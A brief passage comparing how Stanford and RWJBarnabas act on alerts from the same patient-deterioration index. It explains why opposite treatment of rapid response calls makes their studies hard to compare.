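Stanford and RWJBarnabas use the same index with similar thresholds, but Stanford alerts the ward's own staff and RWJBarnabas alerts an outside team. The two studies do not offer a useful comparison of these routes because they treat rapid response calls in opposite ways. Stanford counted a call to the team as a failure, since the aim was to deal with the problem before anyone needed the team. At RWJBarnabas, the alert was meant to increase the number of evaluations by the team. To compare the two routes, researchers would have to measure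 deaths in the same way at both, among all patients who reached the same score.
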